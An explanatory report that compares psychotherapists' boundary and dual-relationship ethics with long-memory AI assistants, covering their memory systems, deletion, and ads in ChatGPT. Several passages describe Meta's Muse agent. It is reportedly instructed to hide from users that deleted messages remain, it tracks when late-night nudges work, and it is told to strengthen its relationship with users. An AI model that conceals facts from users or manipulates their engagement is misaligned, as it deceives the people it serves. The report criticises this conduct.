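# What Therapist Boundary Ethics Can Teach Long-Memory Personal AI Assistants

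## What is a long-memory assistant, and why compare it with a therapist?

A long-memory assistant is a general-purpose AI assistant that stores information about a user and uses it in later conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now work this way. People use them to write emails, plan meals and fix code, and many also tell them about their marriages, debts and panic attacks.

Psychotherapists have been hearing that kind of thing for more than a century. Over the past several decades, their professional bodies have written rules about what therapists may and may not do. Many of these rules concern boundaries, the limits of appropriate conduct in a professional relationship. For instance, a therapist should generally not become a client's landlord, and should not end therapy without warning.

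Assistants and therapists have enough in common that it is worth asking which of these rules an assistant, or the company that runs it, should follow. An assistant is still not a therapist, though, and nobody wrote the rules with software in mind. Companion apps, which are AI products sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional company, raise some of the same problems more openly. The general-purpose assistant is the harder case, because most of its users did not come for company.

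### How an assistant remembers

A large language model writes an assistant's replies. It takes in text and produces a continuation, and by itself it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Ordinary software around the model provides the memory by saving notes about the user and pasting them into the text the model receives next time.

Suppose that in March a user asks for help with a cover letter and mentions having moved in with a sister after a separation. The assistant first has to pick out what is worth keeping. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the company's assistant, Claude, saves individual topics as the user chats, whereas an older version summarised past conversations and refreshed the summary every 24 hours. Either way, the software keeps a short text, such as "March: separated, living with sister, looking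 for work", separate from the transcript.

Notes can go stale, since by June the user may have a job and a flat. It helps to date each entry and to keep a running summary of recent conversations that replaces older summaries. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system for combining memories and cites staleness, errors and scale (hundreds of millions of users over several years) as the reasons for building it.

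The model can also change the store. Developers give it tools, which are commands that the surrounding software runs when the model writes them in the right form. One adds an entry, another deletes one, and others search old transcripts. A user who types "remember this" or "forget what I said about my sister" can trigger one of these commands. Claude's search of past chats uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages related to the current question and adds them to the model's input.

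Now the user opens a new conversation and asks about cheap holidays. The software puts the stored notes before the question and sends both to the model. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how models use stored memories, describes the simplest version in symbols. The user's memory is a set of statements, *M* = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ}. The prompt is *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], where *q* is the new question and ‖ means that one text follows the other. The model then generates its reply from *p*. Many products insert the whole set, so the separation and the sister's spare room come before the holiday question whether or not they are relevant.

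This process does not change the model itself. The assistant's memory is closest to a clinic's case file, and the assistant works rather like a stand-in therapist who has never met the client and reads the notes before every session. So somebody can read, correct or delete an assistant's memory, which nobody can do with what a therapist remembers. Training is separate from this process. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the user leaves a particular setting on.

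### What the products keep, and what users can see or delete

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's Dots, assistants that keep working on a project between conversations, start with that same memory and then learn how the user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Gemini can use a person's email, calendar, photos, searches and YouTube history if the person connects them, and Google promises insights about "your relationships, and people in your world".

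Claude's defaults are narrower, excluding sensitive subjects such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity unless the user decides otherwise. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of someone with a gluten allergy who can switch sensitive topics on rather than explain it every week. Even then, Claude does not store criminal history or immigration status. OpenAI instead warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and suggests a temporary chat for anything the user wants to keep out. The default matters a great deal for a comparison with therapy because clients talk so much about health, belief and identity.

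Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, keeps the most detailed record that outsiders have described. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the user. For TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), a reporter read Muse's internal instructions and found that every hour it updates files on the user and on people the user has mentioned in chats, messages and emails, including people who have never used Muse. The files cover how these people met, what they quarrel about, and the "tensions and alliances" among them. Muse also infers goals the user has not stated and tracks which prompts get a response. One example in the instructions describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. Meta did not dispute the findings and replied that Muse remembers what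 matters most to people so it can be a helpful assistant.

All four companies let users see some of this. Claude's settings list every remembered topic. In November 2026, Google began rolling out a summary for Gemini that sorts what it holds into categories such as background, relationships and work, and includes a history of changes. Google officially offers it to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working on a free account elsewhere. ChatGPT provides a high-level summary, which OpenAI says is incomplete. Muse users can open the agent's own files, including its instructions, which is more than most companies offer, though TIME doubts that many users know they can.

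Deleting a memory is harder than viewing it, because the same fact may be stored in several places. To remove a saved memory fully, a ChatGPT user has to delete both the memory and the chat where it first came up, then check the summary, the files and any connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the subject but doesn't delete the source information. Deleting a Claude conversation doesn't delete the memory entries that came from it. Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and also disconnect the app that holds the information, since either step alone may not be enough.

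Muse users can tell the agent to forget something. Fast Company Middle East reports that they can also choose how much access it gets to each app, such as letting it read email but not send it. But the original message may remain after the agent is told to forget it, and TIME found that Meta instructs the agent not to point this out. Incomplete deletion is a common engineering problem, but with this instruction Meta is also deciding what users get to know about it.

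### From errands to confidences

Many people who confide in an assistant did not set out to. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a study of how assistants support people through mental health crises, describes a common pattern in earlier research. People begin with everyday questions and practical tasks, and disclose sensitive concerns only after trust has built up. The paper compares this to social penetration theory, a psychological account of friendship in which intimacy and disclosure grow through shared experience. Some users' relationships with a chatbot never deepen.

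The material can accumulate, though. For their simulations, Min and colleagues used chat histories donated by 22 people. Each history covered at least six months, and the median history contained 364 sessions. The donors already discussed their daily lives and health with a chatbot, so they are not typical users, but the comparison with therapy is most relevant to users like them.

A product's label seems to make less difference to how people use it than one might expect. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 heavy users, half using ChatGPT and half using Replika, a companion app, and interviewed 30. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. Users of both liked the humanlike warmth, as well as the constant availability and unlimited tolerance that no human offers. Because the survey included only people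 who spent more than three hours a week with one of the two, it cannot show how common any of this is.

A broader sample comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before its experiment began. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT accounted for 68%, compared with 5% for products designed for companionship. The wording doesn't make clear whether these last two figures are shares of all respondents or only of those who had used AI in this way, but the gap is large either way.

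The 33% includes anyone who turned to a chatbot once after a bad day, and most people still don't confide in one regularly. But 8% of adults every week is a lot of people, and most of this use evidently involves products sold for other purposes.

In the experiment that followed, participants talked for a month to an AI model, which researchers had adjusted in different versions to be warm and friendly or formal and distant. Participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged about 68 out of 100 across all versions, and it was only about two and a half points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. If that holds outside a paid study, making assistants less friendly would not stop people from confiding in them.

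### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

A therapist is a fiduciary, someone bound to act in another person's interest because that person must trust them. *Professional Boundaries and Ethical Obligations in Saudi Arabia* (Alotaibi and Alotaibi, 2026), which draws on the general literature of clinical ethics as well as Saudi law, attributes the need for this duty to the unequal positions of therapist and client. The therapist has specialised knowledge, institutional power and access to very sensitive information, while the client often arrives distressed, dependent or less able than usual to look after their own interests. Clients disclose a great deal, while therapists disclose little and choose what they share. Treatment requires that imbalance, but it also gives a therapist the means to exploit a client emotionally, sexually or financially.

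Most of this has a counterpart in a long-memory assistant. The user discloses, and the assistant has no life to disclose in return. The company knows how the system works and what it has stored and inferred, while the user sees a summary that may be incomplete. Some users are lonely or in crisis when they write. Users also trust the assistant enough to tell it these things.

Trust alone does not make someone a fiduciary, however. A user's reliance on an assistant is a reason why somebody might owe the user a duty of loyalty, but it doesn't show that anybody has accepted one. Therapists accept this duty when they enter the profession and can lose their licence to practise if they break it, whereas an assistant has no such licence.

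An assistant also has no treatment goal. When a therapist departs from usual practice, say by attending a client's wedding, colleagues can ask whether it served the therapy. An assistant that helps with both tax forms and grief has no single purpose by which to judge its conduct, and it would be odd to give it one without asking the user.

An assistant is also normally available at all times, which Alotaibi and Alotaibi treat as a lapse in therapy. Therapy usually happens at a set time and then stops, and they worry that messaging apps erode that limit. The client learns that reassurance is always available outside the session, and the therapist learns that replying calms the client now, even though it may deepen the dependence later. They present this as a clinical risk but did not measure it.

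Some differences favour the assistant. Therapists have needs of their own, and one who is lonely, infatuated or desperate to rescue somebody can do serious damage. There is no good reason to think that an assistant wants a user's admiration or money in that way. But the company that runs it does want money, and may want more of the user's time and data. The self-interest that boundary rules guard against is therefore still present, but it belongs to people the user never meets.

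Those people also deal with millions of users at once. A bad therapist harms the clients on one caseload, but a bad change to an assistant reaches everyone who uses it, possibly overnight. A good correction can reach them just as quickly. Muse agents also strip names from what they have learned, for example about when nudges persuade people best, and pass the lessons to Meta to improve the product. Therapists also use what they learn from one client to treat the next, but nobody in a private practice can compare how easily several million people are persuaded.

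### "Nobody agreed to therapy"

Someone could fairly object that a therapist is the wrong comparison. An assistant is a tool that people use for a job. Earlier research that Manoli and colleagues review found that users tend to see their exchanges with assistants as transactional, with a clear line between themselves and the machine. When people do tell it their troubles, they are keeping a kind of diary, and nobody expects a company that sells diaries to follow a code of ethics. If the assistant is more than a diary, perhaps it is a friend. Friends take sides, answer at midnight and lend each other money, and nobody thinks they need a professional body to set limits for them.

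Above all, people who use an assistant have not agreed to therapy, whereas clients accept its restrictions as part of a treatment they chose. Many people talk to a chatbot precisely because they do not want therapy, and Min and colleagues list freedom from the stigma and cost of traditional care among the attractions. Treating these people as patients would be presumptuous and might spoil what they came for.

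This objection defeats the idea that assistants should behave just like therapists. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that a rule for therapists may also apply to assistants where the same hazard exists. A weekend gardener digging a trench doesn't need a builder's licence, but should still prop up the sides, because an unsupported trench will collapse on a gardener as readily as on a builder.

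Calling the assistant a diary, a friend or a tool leaves out the features that cause the trouble. Unlike a diary, an assistant replies and works out what its user wants but has not said. A friend has usually confided something in return and has a reputation to lose, whereas an assistant, as Min and colleagues put it, lacks "the discretion or accountability of a clinician or friend". Whether people see an AI system as a tool depends partly on how its maker designs it. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants viewed the versions built to seek a relationship as relatively more like a friend than a tool, and an analysis of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. According to TIME, Meta instructs Muse to "strengthen your relationship" with the user, which makes it hard for the company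 to argue that it only sells a tool.

A therapist has to explain at the outset what the work involves, what the risks are and who else may learn of it. A user who starts with cover letters and begins to confide in an assistant over several months may never get such an explanation, which leaves them with less protection than a client telling a therapist the same secrets. The objection about consent still holds in part, because without an agreement to treatment, an assistant has no mandate to diagnose a user, for example, or to steer them towards a healthier life they did not ask for. Rules that restrain the listener should therefore apply to assistants more easily than rules that assume the listener is in charge of a cure.

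### Three questions for each rule

Whether a clinical rule should apply to an assistant has to be decided case by case. For each rule, this report uses three questions that don't come from any professional code. What harm does the rule prevent? Is the cause of that harm present with an assistant? Can the assistant or its maker carry out the rule?

Asking what harm a rule prevents keeps us from applying it to assistants merely because it is old or sounds caring. Asking what causes that harm is mostly a matter of evidence, and the evidence on assistants is still new. Whether anyone can carry out the rule depends partly on the technology and partly on who has the power to act. A model can avoid bringing up a painful memory, but only the company can decide how long to store it or whether to make money from it.

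Therapists are cautious about gifts from clients, though a small, customary present may do no harm. Alotaibi and Alotaibi propose judging any such departure from usual boundaries by whether it protects the client and the treatment or diverts gratification, power or advantage to the clinician. An expensive gift can do the latter by giving the therapist a reason to please the client. A bouquet gives an assistant no such reason, so a rule against accepting one would serve no purpose. But a user who pays more each month to keep a comforting voice available gives the company that runs the assistant an advantage, and the company, unlike the assistant, can change the terms on which it profits.

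## What is a boundary in therapy, and when is crossing one harmful?

The best-known boundary in therapy is the ban on sex with clients, but the agreed fee, the length of a session and the therapist's silence about private matters are boundaries too. The founders of psychoanalysis kept to few of them. Sigmund Freud compared the analyst to an opaque mirror, yet he sent patients postcards, gave them gifts, supported some with money and fed at least one a meal. He analysed his colleague Sándor Ferenczi on country walks and also analysed his own daughter. Melanie Klein encouraged an analysand to follow her on holiday to the Black Forest, where she analysed him for two hours a day as he lay on the bed in her hotel room.

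The American psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard retold these stories in *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), during a wave of lawsuits over sexual misconduct. Freud had at least warned his followers against sex with patients. In the United States of the 1960s and 1970s, however, some therapists encouraged nude encounter groups and even sex between therapists and patients, as Courtois recounts in *Revisiting the Topic of Sexual Boundary Violations by Psychotherapists*. Opinion then turned against such conduct. The plaintiff in *Roy v. Hartogs* (1976) was one of the first women to sue a therapist successfully over sex, according to Pope's *Sex Between Therapists and Clients*, and a year later the American Psychological Association (APA) declared such contact unethical. By the early 1990s, lawyers and licensing boards were also asking about lunches, gifts and first names,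 often because they saw these as signs of an affair.

### Nine places where trouble starts

Gutheil and Gabbard sorted these questions into nine areas, beginning with the therapist's role. They suggest asking, "Is this what a therapist does?" Writing a letter on a client's behalf may be part of that role. But one therapist intruded on a client's work life by writing to the client's employer to rebuke him for giving the client too much work.

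A fixed session length reassures clients that they will have to relive painful things only for a set time. One psychiatrist visited a hospital inpatient from two to six in the morning, blaming scheduling problems, and the relationship eventually became sexual. Therapists disagree about phone calls between sessions. Some consider them necessary for clients who panic that the therapist has disappeared, while others allow them only in emergencies.

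Meeting a client outside the office crosses a boundary of place, which can help or hurt the client. One analyst agreed to attend a client's wedding, then decided not to go because he thought his presence would be a distraction. When the client's first child died, the analyst went to the funeral. The client found both decisions supportive.

Money shows that the relationship is work. Some therapists think the fee is the only material reward they should take from it. *This Couldn't Happen to Me* (Norris, Gutheil and Strasburger, 2003) describes a psychiatrist who sold a client two boats she hadn't seen and bought her silver service, appraised at $1,600, for $200. She sold him her father's coin collection to pay for launching one of the boats. Within a year the bank had repossessed the boat and she was bankrupt.

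Gifts can create unspoken obligations. A therapist offered a crying client a tissue from a hand-tooled leather case and impulsively told her to keep the case. In supervision, the therapist recognised the gift as a bribe to prevent the client's anger. Gutheil and Gabbard considered it an appropriate human response, however, to send flowers to a woman who had given birth after years of infertility. They group services with gifts, and describe a client who began by returning her therapist's library books and ended up cleaning the office in part payment of her bill.

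Clothing rarely matters much, and accusers can exaggerate its importance. In a misconduct allegation that a jury found to be false, one client complained that a therapist had worked with the top two buttons of his shirt undone. Language is subtler. One woman asked her therapist for more than a year to use her first name, and the therapist kept declining. She later said that the surnames had helped her trust the therapist, because her own family had blurred its boundaries to the point of sexual abuse. Surnames might have sounded cold to another client.

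Self-disclosure is anything therapists reveal about themselves. Norris and colleagues note that a client who learns that her therapist is Catholic may find it harder to talk about her abortion. Gutheil and Gabbard thought a handshake was about the limit of physical contact in the legal climate of 1993, but that a therapist should probably not forcefully push away a client who attempts a hug after seven years of successful therapy.

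### The same act can be a crossing or a violation

In 1993 Gutheil and Gabbard used "boundary crossing" as a neutral term for a departure from usual practice, and called it a violation when it did harm. Their 1998 paper, *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings*, uses the term more narrowly, in the sense that has since become common. A crossing does no harm and may help the client, whereas a violation harms or exploits the client. For example, a therapist crosses a boundary by accepting an embrace from a client who arrives with the news that her son has died. Sending a client to collect the therapist's dry cleaning is a violation.

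It is often impossible to tell from the act alone whether crossing a boundary is harmful. A psychoanalyst would struggle to justify following a client into a public toilet, but a behaviour therapist may properly do so late in treatment for a fear of urinating in public, if the client has agreed. The type of therapy, the client's consent, the stage of treatment, the culture of both people and even the local transport can all affect whether an act is acceptable.

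An analyst moved to the American Midwest from Vienna, where men helped women with their coats. He began treating a young woman in September, and by the first cold day she had developed erotic feelings for him that she was too embarrassed to mention. When he stepped forward to take her coat, she felt as though he were about to undress her. He noticed her discomfort, asked about it and did not repeat the gesture.

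Gutheil and Gabbard put considerable weight on whether the therapist and client can talk about a boundary crossing afterward. Therapists who exploit clients seldom invite that kind of conversation. In one example of a therapist who did, she was preoccupied with her mother's illness and blurted out to a client that she would be away visiting her mother. He left looking worried. When she returned, she told him she should not have burdened him with this and asked how he had taken it. He said his own mother had always confided her problems to him, which gave them something useful to work on.

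These definitions are awkward because they depend on harm, which may not show until later. The psychiatrist Kroll (2001), in *Boundary Violations*, complains that nobody has said how long to wait before judging an act's ultimate effect, so the judgment depends heavily on the evaluator's own theory of therapy. He is right that the definitions work better for reviewing an act afterward than for a therapist with a few seconds to decide.

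### Why the therapist stays responsible

Clients initiate most boundary transgressions, according to Psychiatric Times' *Boundary Concerns in Clinical Practice*. Some ask for special treatment, and a few undress in the office. The therapist is still responsible for what happens next because, as Norris and colleagues explain, clients are under no professional code, so only the therapist has undertaken to keep the boundary. The therapist must refuse the request and then explore with the client what lay behind it.

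Courtois goes further and argues that clients cannot consent at all, given the therapist's greater power, status and knowledge. Psychiatric Times instead treats most clients as competent adults, accountable for their own conduct, and still places the duty on the professional. That position is easier to apply outside therapy because it does not require treating the other person as incapable. Most users of a long-memory assistant are also competent adults, but if one begs the assistant to say it loves them, the company is still responsible for how it trained the assistant to reply.

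### Do small crossings lead to grave violations?

Much of the anxiety about gifts and lunches comes from a belief that small boundary crossings lead to larger ones. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a common sequence in which therapist and client start using first names, bring personal conversation into sessions, and move from pats on the shoulder to hugs. They then take trips outside the office, hold sessions over lunch, go out to dinners and films, and finally have sex. Gutheil and Gabbard add that going directly from talking to intercourse is quite rare.

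The evidence comes mainly from retrospective studies of known offenders. Gabbard studied a series of psychiatrists who had had sex with patients and reported that a gradual erosion of boundaries came first in the vast majority of cases. Kroll accepts this but denies that it supports the usual conclusion that small crossings, such as using first names, are dangerous. We would also need to know how many therapists use first names and never exploit anyone, and a series made up only of offenders doesn't include those therapists.

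How well a therapist's move to first names predicts sex with a client depends on how many other therapists also use first names. Pope pooled national surveys in which therapists reported on their own conduct, and about 4.4% admitted to sex with a client (7% of men and 1.5% of women). In a hypothetical group of 1,000 therapists, that rate gives 44 offenders. If 40 of them began by moving to first names, and 560 of the other therapists also use first names, then 40 of the 600 who do so are offenders, or one in fifteen. If only 40 of the others use them, the figure is 40 out of 80, or one in two. A researcher who interviewed only the 44 offenders could not tell which case was true, because their stories would be the same in both.

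Even a rate of one in two would not prove that using first names causes exploitation. A therapist who already wants an affair will probably start with small steps, and would find different ones if a licensing board banned first names. A review by Bates and Brodsky concluded that the best single predictor of exploitation is that the therapist has exploited a patient before, which suggests that the risk depends heavily on the therapist. But some therapists do seem to drift into it. Norris and colleagues, drawing on their work as consultants, describe clinicians who were ill, lonely or going through a divorce and came to see one client as special, then made exceptions for them while telling themselves that nothing was wrong.

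A run of crossings can therefore be a useful warning sign, whether or not it is a cause. A colleague who notices one has good reason to ask questions, but a licensing board doesn't have good reason to assume an affair. The Massachusetts board made that assumption when it inferred sexual relations between a doctor and a patient from an "undisputed level of intimacy", and the doctor was eventually cleared.

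### What sex with a therapist does to clients

There is direct evidence that sex between therapists and clients is harmful, so the ban on it does not depend on the escalation argument. For *Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists* (1991), Pope and Vetter wrote to 1,320 randomly selected American psychologists and received 647 usable replies. About half of the respondents had seen at least one client who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist, and together they reported 958 such clients.

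The psychologists judged that about 90% of these clients had been harmed. About 14% had attempted suicide, 1% had died by suicide, and 11% had needed a hospital stay that the psychologist attributed at least partly to the sexual relationship. Only 17% of those harmed had fully recovered. Among women, harm was more common when the sex began before therapy ended (95%) than when it began afterwards (80%). For men the figures were 80% and 86%, a difference that Pope and Vetter could not explain and thought might be due to chance in the sampling.

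Pope and Vetter acknowledged the survey's weaknesses. It covered only clients who had gone to another psychologist, which unharmed clients have less reason to do. But it also left out anyone too badly hurt to trust a therapist again. The figures rest on the second psychologist's memory and opinion. About a third of the clients had experienced incest or other sexual abuse as children, and a tenth had experienced rape, so it was hard to tell which event had caused which injury. Because only 16% of psychologists had answered an earlier Californian survey, Pope and Vetter kept the form to one page, which left no room to ask about the respondents' other clients for comparison.

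Pope describes other studies that compared these clients with people who had sex with doctors who were not therapists, and with therapy clients who had no sexual contact with their therapist. Some relied on standardised tests or independent clinicians instead of the next therapist's opinion. Pope concludes that clients who have had sex with a therapist are at higher risk of suicide than the general population and other groups of patients.

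The 90% figure is too uncertain to apply to every such client, but the rule can be justified even if the true figure is much lower. Pope and Vetter compare it to the law on drunk driving, which is reasonable even though most drunken journeys cause no damage. A flat ban makes sense when the possible injury is grave and the ban deprives clients of nothing they need. A ban on lifts home or condolences is much harder to justify this way.

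### The case against rigid rules

By 1998 Gutheil and Gabbard thought that their own field's ideas about boundaries were being applied too rigidly. An internist phoned a patient one evening to see whether she was all right, because she had burst into tears while telling him about several deaths in the family. She reported him to the licensing board for calling her at home. In another case, a board judged a case manager by the standards of a psychoanalyst, although her job was to give practical help. She had accompanied the client to appointments and taken both their families to the beach. The litigation turned up no evidence of harm or exploitation. Gutheil and Gabbard asked boards and courts to examine each case in its context instead of working from lists of forbidden acts.

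Kroll thinks this concedes too little. He questions why anyone should describe offering a tissue as crossing a boundary at all, even in kind terms. In his view, Gutheil and Gabbard judged all other therapists by the habits of one school, psychoanalysis. He also insists that coldness does harm, and repeats the story of a trainee analyst who stayed so strictly neutral that he could not respond to a client's distress about her seriously ill baby. He still did not ask about the child at the next session, and the client quit. Kroll admits that selected stories can prove almost anything, but he also cites a fairly large study of trauma patients by Dalenberg, which relied on the patients' own reports. These patients were much more distressed when therapists rejected a request for touch or personal information without explanation than when therapists disclosed a little or explained their decision.

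Norris and colleagues answer that such critics are few and that the vast majority of practitioners still consider sensitivity to boundaries essential. That may be true, but a majority view doesn't show whether strict boundaries help clients. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, citing a 2002 text co-written by the psychologist Arnold Lazarus, recommends flexibility so that therapists can meet each client's needs. But *The Gray Areas of Boundary Crossings and Violations* (2003) warns that vague standards expose therapists to ruinous second-guessing, which can make them more rigid in self-defence.

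One solution is to give therapists a procedure for deciding whether to cross a boundary. *A practical approach to boundaries in psychotherapy* (Pope and Keith-Spiegel, 2008) offers one with nine steps and discusses the reasoning errors therapists commonly make when deciding. It adds nine more steps for repairing the damage when a crossing goes wrong.

A case in Psychiatric Times shows this kind of care in practice. A therapist driving home in a blizzard sees his last client of the day struggling through deep snow and offers him a lift, which a rule against meeting clients outside the office would have forbidden. He doesn't continue the session in the car or talk about his own life. At the next appointment he asks how the client felt about the ride, and he writes down what he did and why.

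### The codes now in force

Several professional codes are changing. American psychologists still work under the APA's code as amended in 2016. The consultation on a draft replacement closed in March 2025, with comments from 66 groups (Society of Addiction Psychology, 2025). The programme for the APA's August 2026 convention, APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, still listed a session on the "current draft".

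The latest completed code for counsellors is the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014), which applies until the association's board replaces it. Its revisers hoped the board would adopt a new version at its autumn 2026 meeting, according to NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics*, and in June 2026 the association was still promising to publish it that autumn. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy has a code dated January 2026. In Australia, the national Psychology Board has applied its own code to all psychologists since 1 December 2025, while the Australian Psychological Society keeps a separate one for its members, according to IAAP's *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology*.

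### Which boundaries an assistant can have

Physical contact and clothing have no counterpart in an assistant that works by text or voice, although clothing might be relevant to a companion app with an animated character. The best studies of harm concern sex between a therapist and a client, so their figures can't be used to estimate how an assistant might harm its users. Any case for limits on an assistant has to rest on the milder boundaries, where the clinical evidence is weaker and context matters more.

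For an assistant, the boundary around time becomes a question of constant availability. Part of the clinical worry disappears, because a user who writes at three in the morning isn't keeping anyone awake. But a chat has no fixed end at which to stop reliving something painful, unless the user or the software sets one. An assistant that starts the conversation itself is more like the psychiatrist who turned up at two in the morning. Meta's Muse, which tracks whether a user responds better to nudges late in the evening, comes uncomfortably close to this.

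An assistant on a phone has no consulting room, so the boundary of place concerns how far the user lets it into the rest of their life, through email, calendars and other accounts. A user might welcome help drafting a complaint to an employer, but if the assistant sent it without being asked, it would cross the same boundary as the therapist's angry letter. The role boundary is harder to apply, because a therapist's rules about holding several roles would forbid much of what people want from a general-purpose assistant.

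The boundary around money applies to an assistant's subscription and, less obviously, to services the user provides. Gutheil and Gabbard warn that when a therapist lets bills go unpaid, a jury may wonder whether the client is paying "in some other currency". The same question applies to a free assistant. If the company uses conversations to improve its products, the user is doing some work for the company, a little like the client who cleaned the office. This can be fair if the user knows about it and can refuse.

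Therapy's boundary around language applies to assistants almost unchanged. The company decides whether its assistant uses pet names or an intimate tone, and as with surnames in therapy, some people will find the more formal choice cold. For an assistant, self-disclosure means claiming to have feelings. When a therapist talks about her sick mother, the client may start taking care of the therapist. An assistant that tells a user it was lonely while they were away invites the same role reversal, and there is no good evidence that it was lonely. The company can train it not to make such claims, and a user who needs help with a tax return or a divorce loses nothing as a result.

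Gutheil and Gabbard's question of whether people can discuss a crossing is useful here too. If an assistant brings up an old quarrel and the user objects, it can explain where it got the information and how to remove it. Meta instructs Muse not to point out when an original message remains after a request to forget it, which works against such conversations.

Researchers could easily repeat the escalation mistake with assistants. Suppose they interview people who became badly dependent on an assistant and find that most had nicknamed it early on. We would learn very little from that until somebody counted the users who chose a nickname and were fine. A company is in a better position to do this than Kroll's colleagues were, because it has records of both groups. With users' consent, it could follow everyone who chose a nickname in January, along with similar users who did not, and compare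 how the two groups were doing in December.

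## What goes wrong when one assistant fills several roles?

Suppose a psychology professor is also a graduate student's therapist, and the student fails to advance towards a doctorate because of something the professor learned in therapy. Clipson (2005) uses this example in *Misuse of Psychologist Influence* to show the harm that a multiple relationship can do. In a multiple relationship, also called a dual relationship, a professional holds a second role towards the same client. The harm in this example came from using what the professor heard as a therapist to make an academic decision.

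A long-memory assistant can be a person's confidant, secretary, shopping agent and advertising channel in one afternoon, and it can use the same memories in all four roles.

### When is a second role unethical?

Standard 3.05 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002) applies to psychologists in the United States who have another role with a client, such as landlord. It also applies to those who have a relationship with somebody close to the client, such as a sister, or who promise either person a different relationship in future.

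The psychologist must not enter the second relationship if it "could reasonably be expected to impair" objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or if it otherwise risks exploiting or harming the client. Multiple relationships without those risks "are not unethical", so a psychologist who buys bread at a client's bakery has probably done nothing wrong. The test depends on what someone could expect beforehand, so a psychologist can fail it even if no harm follows. This also makes it easier to apply in advance than the distinction between a boundary crossing and a boundary violation.

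According to Clipson, a second role spoils a therapist's work. A therapist who hopes to become friends with a client will find it hard to confront them, and even the promise of a later friendship can make both of them less honest.

Under Standard 3.06, on conflicts of interest, a psychologist should not take on a professional role when an existing interest, including a financial one, could impair the work or expose the client to harm. This rule fits assistants rather well, since many users begin with errands and only later confide in the assistant. By then the company already has commercial interests, and nobody decides whether the assistant should accept the new role.

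Two other standards have no exception for harmless cases. Standard 3.08 prohibits psychologists from exploiting people over whom they have authority, including clients. Standard 5.06 prohibits them from making uninvited sales approaches in person, directly or through agents, to therapy clients or other people vulnerable to undue influence.

Second roles are still common among therapists. Clipson cites a 1989 survey by Borys and Pope of more than 4,000 psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. Of these, 21% had bought goods or services from at least a few clients, and 10% had given therapy to a current student or supervisee. The survey didn't establish how often these roles hurt anyone, and Clipson found surprisingly little research on nonsexual multiple relationships.

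### Power, duration and a clear ending

The phrase "reasonably be expected" leaves a lot to the judgement of a psychologist who may want the second relationship. Gottlieb's 1993 model, which Clipson describes, makes that judgement more systematic with three factors. The first is power, the amount of influence the psychologist has over the other person. The second is duration, which matters because power grows over time. The third is how clear the ending is, meaning how likely the two are to have further professional contact.

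The psychologist first rates the existing relationship on all three. If power is high, the relationship is long and the ending is unclear, a second role is probably best avoided. Otherwise the psychologist rates the proposed relationship the same way, then checks whether the two roles are compatible.

Gottlieb borrowed three guidelines from Kitchener for that check. The risk of harm rises as people's expectations of the two roles become less compatible, as the roles' obligations diverge, and as the gap in power and prestige widens. If the second role still looks acceptable, the psychologist consults a colleague and then discusses it with the other person, who is free to refuse.

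The first step in Gottlieb's model is too strict for an assistant. The company holds years of a user's disclosures, the relationship has no planned end, and the user may come back tomorrow. Applied literally, the step would require an assistant to refuse to keep the calendar of almost anyone who had confided in it for long. The check for compatible roles is more useful, because an assistant can be both scheduler and confidant to the same person.

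Clipson also complains that the model leaves out intimacy and doesn't adequately cover what each person needs and intends. Two people may have used an assistant for three years, one for spreadsheets and the other to talk about a failing marriage. Duration and the lack of an ending are the same for both, but the second person has much more to lose if the assistant starts selling things.

### What companies now sell in and around conversations

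OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads appear to adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription that cost $8 a month according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that ads were available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

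The ads carry a label and usually appear below an answer. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence what ChatGPT tells the user. Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks but no chats or memories.

Software still has to read the conversation to choose an ad. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (numerical representations of the text) and looks for matching ads. A language model also interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that past chats and memories can also inform the choice if ad personalisation is on. A user can turn personalisation off and see ads based on the current chat, or give up some free messages and features to see no ads.

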